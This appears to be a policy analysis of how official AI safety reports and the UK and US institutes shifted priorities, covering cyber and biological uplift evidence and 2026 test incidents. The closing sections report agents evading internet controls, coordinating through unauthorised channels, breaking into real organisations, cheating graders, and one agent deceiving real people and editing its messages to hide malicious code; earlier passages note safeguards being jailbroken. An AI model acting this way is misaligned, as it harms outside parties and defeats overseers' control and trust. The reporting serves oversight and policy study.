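All three texts concluded that the systems of the time could not cause a loss of control, but their descriptions of the risk changed. The interim report said some experts considered it a "low-likelihood" risk that deserved attention because it would be so severe. The equivalent sentence in the first edition, published in January 2025, called it a "modest-likelihood" risk. The first edition's summary still described the scenarios as "hypothetical", a word the second edition dropped. The second edition also said that systems were improving in relevant ways and that more of them could detect when they were being tested.

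The language on jobs also became firmer. The 2024 and 2025 editions said general-purpose AI had "the potential to automate" a very wide range of tasks, while the 2026 edition said it "will likely automate" a wide range of cognitive tasks.

Some of these changes may be stylistic. Daniel Privitera was lead writer of the first two texts, and Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl took over for the third. A new writer might delete "hypothetical" because "scenario" already implies it. The changes on cyberattacks are harder to attribute to style, because the finding itself changed from no substantial evidence to active use by criminals.

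### Why one edition a year was too slow

The first edition was already out of date when it appeared in January 2025. It covered evidence up to 5 December 2024, and OpenAI shared early results from its new model o3 between then and publication. In a note at the front, Bengio wrote that o3 had made a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that "many experts, including myself, thought was out of reach until recently". He told readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the group wrote its risk assessments, and that the results could matter for cyberattacks, biological attacks, jobs, loss of control and energy use.

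Nine months later the group began to publish key updates. The first, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, 2025), explained, "Significant changes can occur on a timescale of months, sometimes weeks." Bengio, Clare and Prunkl made the same argument in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, published in the newsletter Transformer the day the update came out.

The group divided the work between two updates. The first came out on 15 October, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *First key update* (2025), and covered new AI capabilities and their implications for a few critical risks. New training techniques let models reason step by step and work on their own for longer. Bengio wrote that these advances created new problems in biological risk, cybersecurity and the oversight of AI systems. The second update followed on 25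 November, and the Australian government lists its subject as technical safeguards and risk management.

The October update covered changes in AI capabilities since January, including how much better AI had become at hacking. The November update covered risk management, including whether developers had better ways to stop a model from helping hackers. Together they updated the first edition's chapters on capabilities and risk management, but only part of its chapter on risks. In his foreword to the October update, Bengio highlights only the biological and cyber risks out of the thirteen, along with the problem of oversight, which is closely related to loss of control.

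His reason for choosing them was that these areas had changed most since January, which explains why a short update would leave out copyright or water use. It doesn't show that the group had already decided to drop those subjects from the next full edition, which advisers were planning from February to July 2025, though the group may have been considering it.

The group doesn't seem to have published another key update since the second edition came out in February 2026. The Australian government still counted only two updates when it revised its pages on them in June 2026. By December 2026, the newest evidence in the second edition was a year old, and ten months had passed since its publication. The year before, the group had thought a slightly shorter gap was too long.

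### One risk through every edition

The AI agent in the hospital example may give worse advice about some groups of patients. What would the hospital's managers have learned about this risk from each edition?

The May 2024 edition had two pages on bias and underrepresentation. Bengio called bias in AI "a well-evidenced problem" that nobody had solved. The examples included AI systems that underestimated how much care patients from marginalised racial and ethnic backgrounds needed, and that disproportionately denied insurance claims from disabled people with complex medical needs. One cause was training data that came mostly from English-speaking and Western cultures. A separate section on technical remedies covered a dispute over whether an AI system can satisfy several definitions of fairness at once. Some researchers thought this impossible in theory, while others had found that the conflicts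 were often small in practice.

Many of the examples came from narrow AI, which does one specific task, such as facial recognition. The report acknowledged this and explained that the field had a long history of research. But it was a weakness in a report about general-purpose AI, because findings about a biased facial recognition system may not apply to a chatbot.

In the first edition of the International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, the section on bias grew to eight pages. The report's key findings included new evidence of discrimination by general-purpose systems, some of it in subtler forms. It added political opinion to the list of things a model might be biased about, and counted biased outputs among the harms that were "already well established". It no longer had a separate section on fairness remedies, but its summary still described techniques for reducing bias and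 the trade-offs with accuracy and privacy.

Bias was not among the stated subjects of either update that autumn.

The February 2026 edition had no section on bias. According to a footnote to its scope note, the earlier edition had covered bias and the new one was narrower. In the chapter on what AI can do, Bengio and colleagues still reported one related finding, that systems "underperform in languages that are less common in their training data". In 2024 the report had treated this problem as a source of harm to people whom the data represented poorly, but now it treated it as a limit on performance. The managers might also look under reliability, where the summary includes "misleading advice". That would help if the agent gave bad advice to everybody, but they wouldn't learn from it that the advice could be worse for some patients than for others.

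The section on bias disappeared after the evidence had become stronger and more relevant to general-purpose AI. New evidence therefore can't explain its removal, although it can explain the report's statements about cyberattacks.

### The reasons for narrowing the scope

In his foreword to the second edition, Bengio wrote that "following extensive consultation" the group had narrowed the report to "emerging risks", which he defined as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. He thought careful analysis was especially valuable there because so much was uncertain. He also thought a narrower report would complement other work, including that of the United Nations' new scientific panel on AI. He did not say whom the group had consulted or what those people had asked for.

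The scope note justifies the narrower scope by citing the declaration that countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023. The declaration singled out the "frontier" of AI as a source of particular risks from misuse, loss of control and cyberattacks, but also recognised wider effects on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy. The narrower scope is consistent with the declaration but not required by it, since the first two texts followed from the same summit and covered both kinds of risk.

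Bengio had changed his mind. In 2024 he called comprehensive coverage of the risks "a top priority" and said he wanted the next report to be even more comprehensive, though he accepted that breadth might reduce depth. In January 2025 the International AI Safety Report said only that nobody had yet decided the scope of future reports.

The idea of an emerging risk only partly explains which sections stayed. The International AI Safety Report included risks that were already causing documented harm, even though the term suggests harms that haven't happened yet. It kept AI-generated media and cybersecurity weaknesses while stating that harms from both "now have robust empirical evidence", so strong evidence was not a reason for removal. Cloning someone's voice to commit fraud doesn't require the newest model either, since the interim report had already described research on that danger from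 a few years before.

Energy use can reasonably be called a frontier risk, because developers have made their best models partly by using more computing power. Bengio named energy among the subjects that the o3 results affected. There was also considerable uncertainty about it. The 2024 edition reported that scientists still disagreed about how to measure the water that AI uses.

The definition therefore leaves a lot to judgement. The group probably also considered what its own experts could do well and what others were likely to cover. That would be a reasonable way to plan a report, and would count as specialisation in the sense used for the institutes.

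The case that the removals were a political retreat under industry pressure is weak, because no published document shows a company or a government asking for one. Copyright, energy use and market concentration are awkward subjects for AI companies. Bengio kept private companies out of the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest, but Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft were among the companies that reviewed drafts of the second edition. However, the same four companies also reviewed the first edition, which kept all thirteen risks.

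### Whether a narrower list hides established harms

The easiest argument against narrowing the list comes from the January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which divided the main risks by strength of evidence. It described harms from scams, sexual images made without consent or showing children, biased outputs, unreliable answers and privacy violations as "already well established". It said evidence was "gradually emerging" for effects on jobs, AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks, and loss of control. The edition published a year later still had a section on every risk in the second group, but none on bias or privacy, which were in the first.

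This matters because the report is meant to give governments a shared scientific basis for their decisions. A minister who reads only the summary of the second edition will find eight risks and could reasonably conclude that bias is no longer a serious one. The footnote would correct that impression, but few ministers are likely to read it. It gives only bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as examples of the dropped risks, and doesn't mention market concentration or the gap between countries.

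The objection is weaker for privacy than for bias. Leaving out privacy in 2026 hid less, because the first edition had reported that researchers had found no evidence of "widespread" privacy violations linked to general-purpose AI, even though individual cases were well established.

Some people already thought the report too narrow before the cuts. In a formal note in the interim report, Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's representative on its advisory panel, asked for future editions to assess effects on education, democratic processes and the information people rely on. He also said the lack of attention to human rights assessments carried out before AI systems are built or released was a "significant omission". In March 2025, *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* criticised the first edition for concentrating on technical ways to reduce risk. It argued that technical tests typically aren't designed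 to capture the context in which people use a system, and that a reliable system is not necessarily safe.

The second edition partly addressed that criticism. One section covers how society can withstand and recover from AI-related shocks, for example by strengthening critical infrastructure, and another covers institutional as well as technical problems. But the edition moved further from what Seoighe had asked for. Neither he nor the paper was responding to the narrowing, which seems to have attracted little public criticism.

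Bengio's answer to the objection is that other bodies assess the wider harms. But the UN panel he pointed to did not release even a preliminary report until 1 July 2026, five months after the second edition. In the spring of 2026, neither group had published an up-to-date international assessment of AI bias.

The promise has since been at least partly kept. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists seven domains in the panel's findings, one of which names the environment. Bias and privacy would fit under "human rights, information and democracy", and market concentration under the economic implications. The list doesn't mention copyright, though it could come under several headings. The headings are very broad, so the panel may well give a subject like bias less space than the eight pages it had in the January 2025 edition.

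The panel's work also overlaps with the second edition, since both cover security, reliability and human autonomy. Bengio co-chairs the panel, which should make it easier to avoid gaps between the two reports. But his statement at its launch was about deceptive AI behaviour and catastrophic harm, the subjects his first report had kept. The other co-chair, Maria Ressa, warned that on its present course humanity would "fail to realize the gains" that AI promises.

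The reply is fair on balance, though it came late. Nobody is known to have taken over testing unreleased models for bias after the UK institute dropped the subject, whereas Bengio's group named a successor, which then published a report on many of the same topics. If specialisation means that another body takes over the work, it explains the changes to the scientific report better than the changes at either institute.

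But the UN panel, like Bengio's group, was set up to assess existing evidence. If no institute checks unreleased models for bias, neither group will have results for those models to report, however wide its scope.

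## Does new evidence explain the priority given to cyber and biological risks?

Most of the strong evidence that AI models can hack arrived after the two institutes had chosen cyber and biological misuse as priorities. When Kyle renamed the UK institute in February 2025, AI models could already answer biology questions better than people with PhDs, but no model had yet solved one of the institute's expert-level hacking tasks. The most striking hacking results came in 2026. A biology laboratory trial reported in February 2026 found that beginners with AI did about as well as beginners with only the internet.

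### Tests of single hacking skills

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published on 18 December 2025, is the fullest public account of the institute's tests. It covers two years of testing.

The institute grades its hacking tasks by how much experience a person would need to do them. In late 2023 the best models succeeded less than 9% of the time on apprentice tasks, which suit someone with one to three years' experience. Two years later they succeeded half the time. In 2025 the institute tested the first model that could do any of the expert tasks, which typically require more than ten years' experience.

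The institute also measures the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, based on how long the task would take a human expert. That length rose from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour in mid-2025, and the institute estimated that it was doubling about every eight months.

The estimate soon looked too slow, and by February 2026 the institute put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months, this time for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Two models released that spring, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, exceeded even this faster trend, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. But the institute had timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and estimated the times for the rest. Only six tasks took eight hours or more, and the newest models solved nearly all of them, so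 the task set can no longer measure how capable these models are. The institute also capped the amount of text a model could process on each task to keep results comparable over the years, so the results understate what models can do with a higher limit.

These tasks test whether a model can find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system. In the hospital example, those are only the criminal's first two steps, and a model that is good at each step separately may still fail to get from one to the next.

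### Practice networks, from "The Last Ones" to "Zero Energy"

The institute tests longer attacks by building simulated company networks and telling a model to break into them. In the December 2025 results, models did increasingly well on the easiest of the first three stages of one network, but rarely managed the other two.

Four months later, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish "The Last Ones", the 32-step network on which both institutes later tested Kimi K3. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also reports that it solved 73% of the expert tasks. A later version of the model finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and a second network, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system, in three of ten.

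"The Last Ones" is an easy target, however. The model starts with access to a network that nobody is defending, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. The institute therefore said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

AISI partly addressed that in its next results. On 1 December 2026, its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a network with stronger security and no planted way in. The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, helped review its security. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra broke in on 11 and that a technical fault unrelated to the model stopped the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6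 Sol failed every time.

The attacks were also cheap. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports medians of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The testers gave the models a goal but no instructions, and the models researched a route themselves.

Zorz also lists the test's limitations. The models ran without the safeguards that OpenAI's customers would encounter. Automatic protection software was running, but no person or AI system responded to its alarms. The network was small and had no cloud services, which most real organisations rely on. A mistake in the setup gave the models a better starting position than the institute had intended. Because the models worked alone, the test doesn't measure how much they would help a human attacker.

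Three months earlier, the security company Irregular had tested GPT-6 Astra and found that it could pose "meaningful risk to real-world systems", but in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* the model did not succeed against fully hardened targets. That result and the Zero Energy result can both be right, since "hardened" has no standard meaning and the setup error may have made Zero Energy easier than it looked. The NCSC still treated Zero Energy as a large change, in a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

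In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that it had found models cheating in every one of its cyber evaluations, so any of these scores may overstate the skill that the testers wanted to measure. Limits on computing, by contrast, lower the scores. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the institute's paper on its first two networks, compared seven models and found that results kept improving with larger computing budgets, with no sign of a plateau. The scores are probably better evidence of the direction of change than of what any one model could do to a real company.

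### How far open-weight models trail

Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't withdraw it or keep its safeguards in place. So the time it takes open models to catch up with closed ones is roughly the time defenders have to prepare.

In July 2026 the UK institute estimated that leading open models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in hacking, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the institute gave models five attempts at each of 70 tasks. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well on these tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months before it. On the practice networks it only matched Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before GLM-5.2. The institute trusted the network result less because it had few networks to test on.

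The open models were also cheaper to run. One long attempt at a practice network cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model didn't get as far.

The US institute, CAISI, made a similar estimate. It judged GLM-5.2's overall abilities to be close to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. This estimate covers software and science as well as hacking, so it supports the British one only loosely.

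Neither estimate shows how soon an open model will match the large jump of April 2026. The UK institute warned against inferring this from its comparison, because all the closed models in it came out before the jump. The joint test of Kimi K3, whose developer had promised to release the weights, provides an early hint. In July, Kimi K3 finished "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts, three months after Mythos Preview first did.

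### Attacks outside the laboratory

Tests can't show whether criminals use these abilities, but in February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that criminals and state-associated groups were already doing so. In the best-known case from the months before, Anthropic reported in November 2025 that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude for most of the work in a spying campaign against about thirty organisations, and had got into a few of them. Anthropic could see what the hackers asked Claude to do, but outsiders could not and had to rely on its account. The case also doesn't show that the hackers would have failed without AI.

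For much of 2026 the expected wave of attacks didn't come. Epoch AI, a research group, noted in its review of the evidence that sceptics of the claims about Mythos Preview had pointed out that GPT-5.5 was equally good on several tests and that its launch had caused no catastrophe. In early November the NCSC's experts saw software makers fixing far more flaws than before, but not yet a matching rise in attackers exploiting them (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

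Three weeks later the agency reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, mentions one that reportedly hit the European Commission. The two statements seem slightly at odds, but they may measure different things, because attackers can use AI more without breaking in more often. The NCSC added that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses. AI was making familiar attacks faster and cheaper, partly through "cheap, capable open models". This somewhat supports the UK institute's concern about the gap. It gives much weaker support to the idea that AI gives ordinary criminals abilities they never had, which the agency said these tools did not do.

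### Biology and chemistry: knowledge and laboratory skill

The UK institute began its work on biology and chemistry by comparing models with experts. It wrote more than 280 open-ended questions in each subject, on topics such as experiment design, and gave them to people with PhDs or similar experience. These experts averaged 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. A model first beat the biology experts in early 2024. The institute reported that by 2025 the best models scored up to 60% higher than those experts, and that models were catching up quickly in chemistry.

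Models also passed the experts at troubleshooting, or working out why an experiment has gone wrong, in mid-2024. In mid-2025 they did so on questions that included laboratory photographs. In late 2024 models began to write detailed experimental plans that the institute's graders judged workable, and laboratory staff confirmed some of them by carrying them out. Models could find the pieces of DNA needed for a design but still struggled to put a whole design together.

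The evidence above measures what the model can do by itself. To measure uplift, the institute compared two groups of non-experts who wrote plans for a virology experiment, one using AI and the other using only the internet. The odds of writing a workable plan were 4.7 times higher with AI, with a 95% range of roughly 2.8 to 7.9. The difference in success rates is smaller than the difference in odds. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54% of the AI group would have, which is 2.7 times the rate. That is still a large difference, but the study measured only the plans people wrote.

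Carrying out the plan also takes practical skill. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes a pilot study with staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, argues that skill rather than knowledge is often the main barrier for an untrained person. For example, someone can follow written instructions exactly and still contaminate every sample.

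Active Site, a research organisation, ran the clearest test of that barrier. It recruited 153 beginners in the summer of 2025 and randomly gave half of them access to AI models, while the other half had only the internet. Both groups spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks of the kind needed to produce a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

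With only nine successes, the trial can't rule out a real effect. Its result is compatible with AI making success anywhere from about four times less likely to 2.6 times more likely. There were also signs that AI helped modestly. Among people who stayed for the whole study, 80% of those with AI grew cells successfully, compared with 63% of those without it. The trial does count against a very large effect, though, and Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* notes that many experts had predicted a larger effect than the trial found. They had some reason to, since earlier that year OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models.

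A study done entirely on computers, with no laboratory work, suggested the opposite. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), beginners with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet. They also beat experts without AI on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The study was small, with ten people on the written questions and 47 on the coding tasks.

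Together the two studies suggest that in 2025 AI helped beginners a great deal with the thinking and much less with the hands-on work. The UK institute was somewhat more worried. It wrote that beginners in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. But it gave no comparison with a group that had only the internet, and the heavier users may have succeeded because they tried harder. All these results come from models that are now at least a year old, so the effect may have grown since.

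There is less evidence on chemical weapons than on biological weapons. Models do well on the institute's chemistry questions, but its *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives an uplift figure only for virology, not for chemistry. Official lists nearly always mention chemical and biological risks together, which can give the impression that the evidence for both is equally good.

### Why developers added safeguards

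The second edition of the International AI Safety Report gave a lot of weight to decisions that AI companies made in 2025. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May with extra protection against helping people make biological weapons, and OpenAI did much the same in July for its ChatGPT agent. Neither company had shown that its model would let a beginner build such a weapon, but both acted because they could no longer rule it out.

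As a precaution, that is weaker evidence of danger than a successful uplift trial would be. It is still some evidence, because safeguards cost money and irritate customers with legitimate questions, which gives companies reasons to avoid them. But calling a product too powerful to release without safeguards also advertises it. The best support for these decisions was the evidence on knowledge. Active Site's results, which might have reassured the companies a little, came out months later.

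The UK institute tested the new safeguards. Its experts needed about ten minutes to get one model to answer forbidden biology questions, and more than seven hours with another model released six months later. They eventually got past the safeguards of every system they tried. In the computer-based study, about 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

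In August 2026 OpenAI applied the same reasoning to hacking, announcing that it "cannot rule out" that an upcoming model had reached the highest level of cyber risk in its own framework. By then, results from both institutes' practice networks supported this concern, so the precaution had a firmer basis than the ones on biology.

### The evidence and the decisions in order of date

The table shows when the main findings and decisions came.

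| Date | What happened | Type |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | The UK government lists cyber, chemical and biological misuse among the institute's first tests | Decision |
| Early 2024 | A model first beats experts on the UK institute's biology questions | Evidence |
| May 2024 | The interim international report finds little evidence of a present danger from hacking or biology | Report edition |
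| October 2024 | The UK institute leaves bias off its list of priorities | Decision |
| November 2024 | The US institute sets up its national security taskforce | Decision |
| Late 2024 | Models begin to write workable laboratory plans | Evidence |
| January 2025 | The first full international report describes growing but limited cyber risks | Report edition |
| 14 February 2025 | Kyle renames the UK institute | Decision |
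| April 2025 at the earliest | A model first solves an expert-level hacking task | Evidence |
| May 2025 | Anthropic adds safeguards because it can't rule out help to beginners | Evidence, indirect |
| 3 June 2025 | Lutnick renames the US institute | Decision |
| November 2025 | Anthropic reports a largely automated spying campaign | Evidence |
| December 2025 | The UK institute publishes two years of results | Evidence |
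| 3 February 2026 | The second international report says attackers actively use AI | Report edition |
| February 2026 | A laboratory trial finds no significant help to beginners | Evidence |
| April 2026 | A model first finishes "The Last Ones" | Evidence |
| July 2026 | The UK institute finds that open models trail by 4 to 7 months | Evidence |
| November 2026 | The NCSC reports a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks | Evidence |
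| 1 December 2026 | The UK institute reports that two models solved Zero Energy | Evidence |

Some of the early dates are uncertain because the UK institute usually dates a result by the model's release, and it sometimes tested the model later. A milestone dated late 2024 may not have reached ministers until 2025. Ministers could also have seen some results long before the public did, because the institute keeps some of them secret.

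The government chose cyber, chemical and biological misuse as the UK institute's first priorities in 2023, before the institute had any results of its own, so its later results can't explain the choice. Choosing before testing is to be expected, since somebody has to suspect a danger before anyone tests for it.

The British renaming came after solid evidence that models knew a lot of biology, but before the strongest evidence of their hacking ability. Kyle's claim of a clear upward trend over 18 months holds up fairly well. If the length of hacking tasks that models could complete doubled every eight months, it grew nearly fivefold in that time, though most of those tasks were still easy for a professional. The public had little means of checking his claim at the time. Ten months later, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* announced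 that Britain was now putting "hard numbers" behind the discussion "for the first time", and those numbers support the trend he described.

On dates alone, new evidence is a more plausible explanation for the American renaming, which followed the first expert-level hacking success and Anthropic's new safeguards. But Lutnick cited neither, and a taskforce covering these subjects had already existed for six months. Of the three fields he called "demonstrable", chemical weapons had the least published evidence.

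New evidence seems to fit as an explanation for the *International AI Safety Report* better than for the UK and US institutes. In 2024 Bengio played down both cyber and biological risks because there were few studies. The Report's wording on hacking became firmer after reports that AI was actually being used for it, and its wording on biology did so after the companies' decisions. The laboratory trial appeared too late for the second edition, whose evidence cutoff was December 2025. A third edition that gave proper weight to evidence both for and against these risks would have to discuss the trial at length.

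*The growth in cyber work during 2026*, visible in the UK institute's blog, also came after strong evidence. But at least two of that year's nine posts on the subject came out before the Mythos Preview result, so that result didn't start the increase. The work takes a long time to prepare. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025), a talk dated 9 February 2025, five days before the renaming, already explained how the institute built its own practice networks.

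Studies of uplift from hacking tools came later still. In September 2025 the UK institute's contractor began a randomised trial with 157 people to measure how much AI helps non-expert attackers. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* described "a significant gap" in knowledge of this. The question is central to any claim about misuse, but both institutes had already made cyber misuse a priority when the trial started.

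### Do institutes find the risks they are funded to measure?

An institute's findings depend partly on what it tests, and this can distort a government's view of AI even when everyone is honest. The UK institute's results show the British government a steep rise in AI hacking ability. They show no trend for bias, because the institute is not known to have repeated its early test of biased career advice on later models.

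Defenders of the institute can argue that it wanted to do more than alarm ministers, because it published results that did nothing to increase its budget. It studied whether chatbots misinform voters, a common fear, and found that people learned about as much from a chatbot as from searching the internet. It also described the limits of its own hacking tests in some detail.

Outside measurements are a stronger reply. Using METR's data on software tasks, the UK institute calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024, close to its own figure of 4.7 months for hacking. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, worked with ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months for hacking since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. These three figures are not fully independent, because they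 all rely on METR's method of comparing models with the time humans need. If that method exaggerates progress, it probably does so in all three. The NCSC's reports of real attacks are especially useful because they don't depend on this method, although the NCSC is another security agency and works closely with the institute.

The outside evidence on biology is mixed. The computer-based study supports the UK institute's finding that AI gives beginners a lot of help with written and coding tasks. Active Site's trial, which is closer to the real danger, found much less benefit. An official who followed independent findings would now be more confident about the threat from hacking than from biological weapons. They might still spend as much on biology, because a single successful biological attack could kill far more people than most cyberattacks. That decision would rest on a judgement about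 severity, which more question sets can't settle.

The outside findings address only part of the objection. They confirm the growth in hacking ability that the UK institute reported, but they don't show that hacking deserved more attention than the harms officials stopped measuring. To support that ranking, a government would need repeated tests of bias on the same models over the same years, preferably before release. Findings on hacking or biology can't replace those tests.

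## Did loss of control leave the official agenda?

Loss of control never left the UK institute's agenda. The UK government assigned the subject to the institute in 2023, and the institute kept funding work on it after Kyle changed the institute's name. In 2026 it became a bigger concern for ministers. That summer OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK institute each disclosed that AI agents had attacked outside people or organisations during hacking tests. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on all nations to agree that humans must keep control of AI. As far as is known, the US institute never made loss of control a separate area of work. In public, the White House treated the hacking-test incidents mostly as a cybersecurity issue.

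### Statements and funded work before the incidents

In the institute's 2023 founding paper, the UK government wrote that "both AI safety and security are in scope" and gave loss of control its own heading. The institute later moved the subject under "autonomous systems". Its testers were to check whether models could copy themselves, deceive people and create more powerful models. Burnham warned in 2026 about AI that builds more powerful AI, a danger the institute had been watching for since its early days.

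In 2025 ministers kept mentioning loss of control but gave it less prominence. The press release on the renaming left it out. Ten days later Kyle wrote to the science committee's chair that nobody knew the full extent of the risks from models themselves, but "we cannot afford to ignore them". In most of their statements, ministers put weapons, hacking and crime first.

The funded work grew over the same period. The institute's research agenda of May 2025 included teams for autonomous systems, control and alignment. The Alignment Project became the institute's largest known grant scheme. In 2025, autonomy, control and alignment also became the most common specific subject on the institute's blog, well before the incidents of the following summer.

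Staff were also worried before July 2026. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), published in May, quotes Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer and an adviser to Keir Starmer, then prime minister. Leung was kept up at night by how fast the technology moved compared with the governments that had to respond to it. The same month, the institute warned that people's ability to oversee AI systems was likely to weaken. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that this ability was weakening, in some respects faster than expected.

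### Agents that attacked real targets

In all three sets of incidents, testers had told AI agents to solve a hacking challenge, typically by breaking into a practice system to find a hidden piece of data. The testers had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do, and the agents then went after real targets.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | UK institute |
|---|---|---|---|
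| When the main events happened | 8 to 19 July 2026 | From April 2026 | 25 to 28 July 2026 |
| When the organisation disclosed its role | 21 July | 30 July | Early August |
| Internet access during the test | Blocked, but the agents got around the controls | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Effect on outsiders | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems and took limited private data | Agents broke into the systems of three organisations | Agents tried to deceive and attack real people, without causing known harm |
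| How it came to light | A security alert, three days after Hugging Face had reported an intrusion | A review of old test runs | A security alert about unusual data transfers |

The OpenAI case was the most serious. It involved Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents stuck on a very hard test went looking for answers elsewhere. They exchanged messages through channels OpenAI had not authorised, divided up the work and sometimes called themselves a "swarm". During the attack, 93% of the tasks they discussed came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

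One agent noted in its reasoning that using Hugging Face's systems was "arguably unauthorized", but the attack went ahead. The agents gained nothing from it. Most of them had already found the correct answer by cheating, but wrongly believed that the grading software would require more.

OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May one of its teams saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not realise what the agents were doing. They fixed some weaknesses and restarted the tests, but by 8 July the agents were on the internet again.

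This malfunction ran for about eleven days before OpenAI's monitoring flagged it. It was not a full loss of control, because the company could still stop the agents once it understood what was happening. People can lose control of an AI system because it resists them or because they don't notice what it is doing, and this episode was much closer to the second.

Anthropic responded to OpenAI's disclosure by checking 141,006 of its own test runs, and found six in which its model Claude had attacked real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the attacks mainly to the way the tests were set up. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but Claude did have access, and neither Anthropic nor its testing partner, Irregular, knew this.

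Three versions of Claude behaved differently when they saw signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that it was inside a real company's systems and carried on. Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, then reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation. The newest, an internal research model, concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic saw this as a hopeful sign, but warned that three isolated cases were not a controlled comparison.

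The UK institute's incident began four days after OpenAI's disclosure. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 actions outside their task. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. A human maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

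Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the institute considered this its clearest example so far of an agent persistently trying to deceive a real person without being told to. The institute could not tell when the agent understood that the people were real.

### What the UK institute changed

The institute stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert and cut off internal access to the most capable models. It then paused its highest-risk cyber tests and promised three changes before resuming them: tighter limits on internet access, monitoring of tests as they run, and tests designed on the assumption that a capable model may go beyond its task. On 1 October, the institute announced that it had made all three changes with help from the NCSC and could resume most of its testing (AI Security Institute, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous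 capabilities*, 2026).

The institute had decided that giving earlier models open internet access was an acceptable risk, and it admitted that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". It planned to have METR review the incident independently.

The institute's mandate already included loss of control and none of these changes altered it, but the incident did change the institute's threat model. Much of the official discussion since 2023 had concerned what might happen once the public, including criminals, could use a model, which is why governments wanted to test models before release. After the incident, the institute wrote that harm could also arise in "an internal research or privileged-access setting" if agents go beyond what anyone authorised. A government's own safety test can be such a setting.

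The agents' unexpected behaviour in July also led the AI Security Institute to test for it deliberately. On 28 September it published an evaluation using simulations, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked software supply chains without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

The institute still depends on the companies to continue such work. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* mentions a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. If that is right, a developer that has had incidents of its own could still decide what the government's testers saw.

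### Do test incidents say anything about catastrophe?

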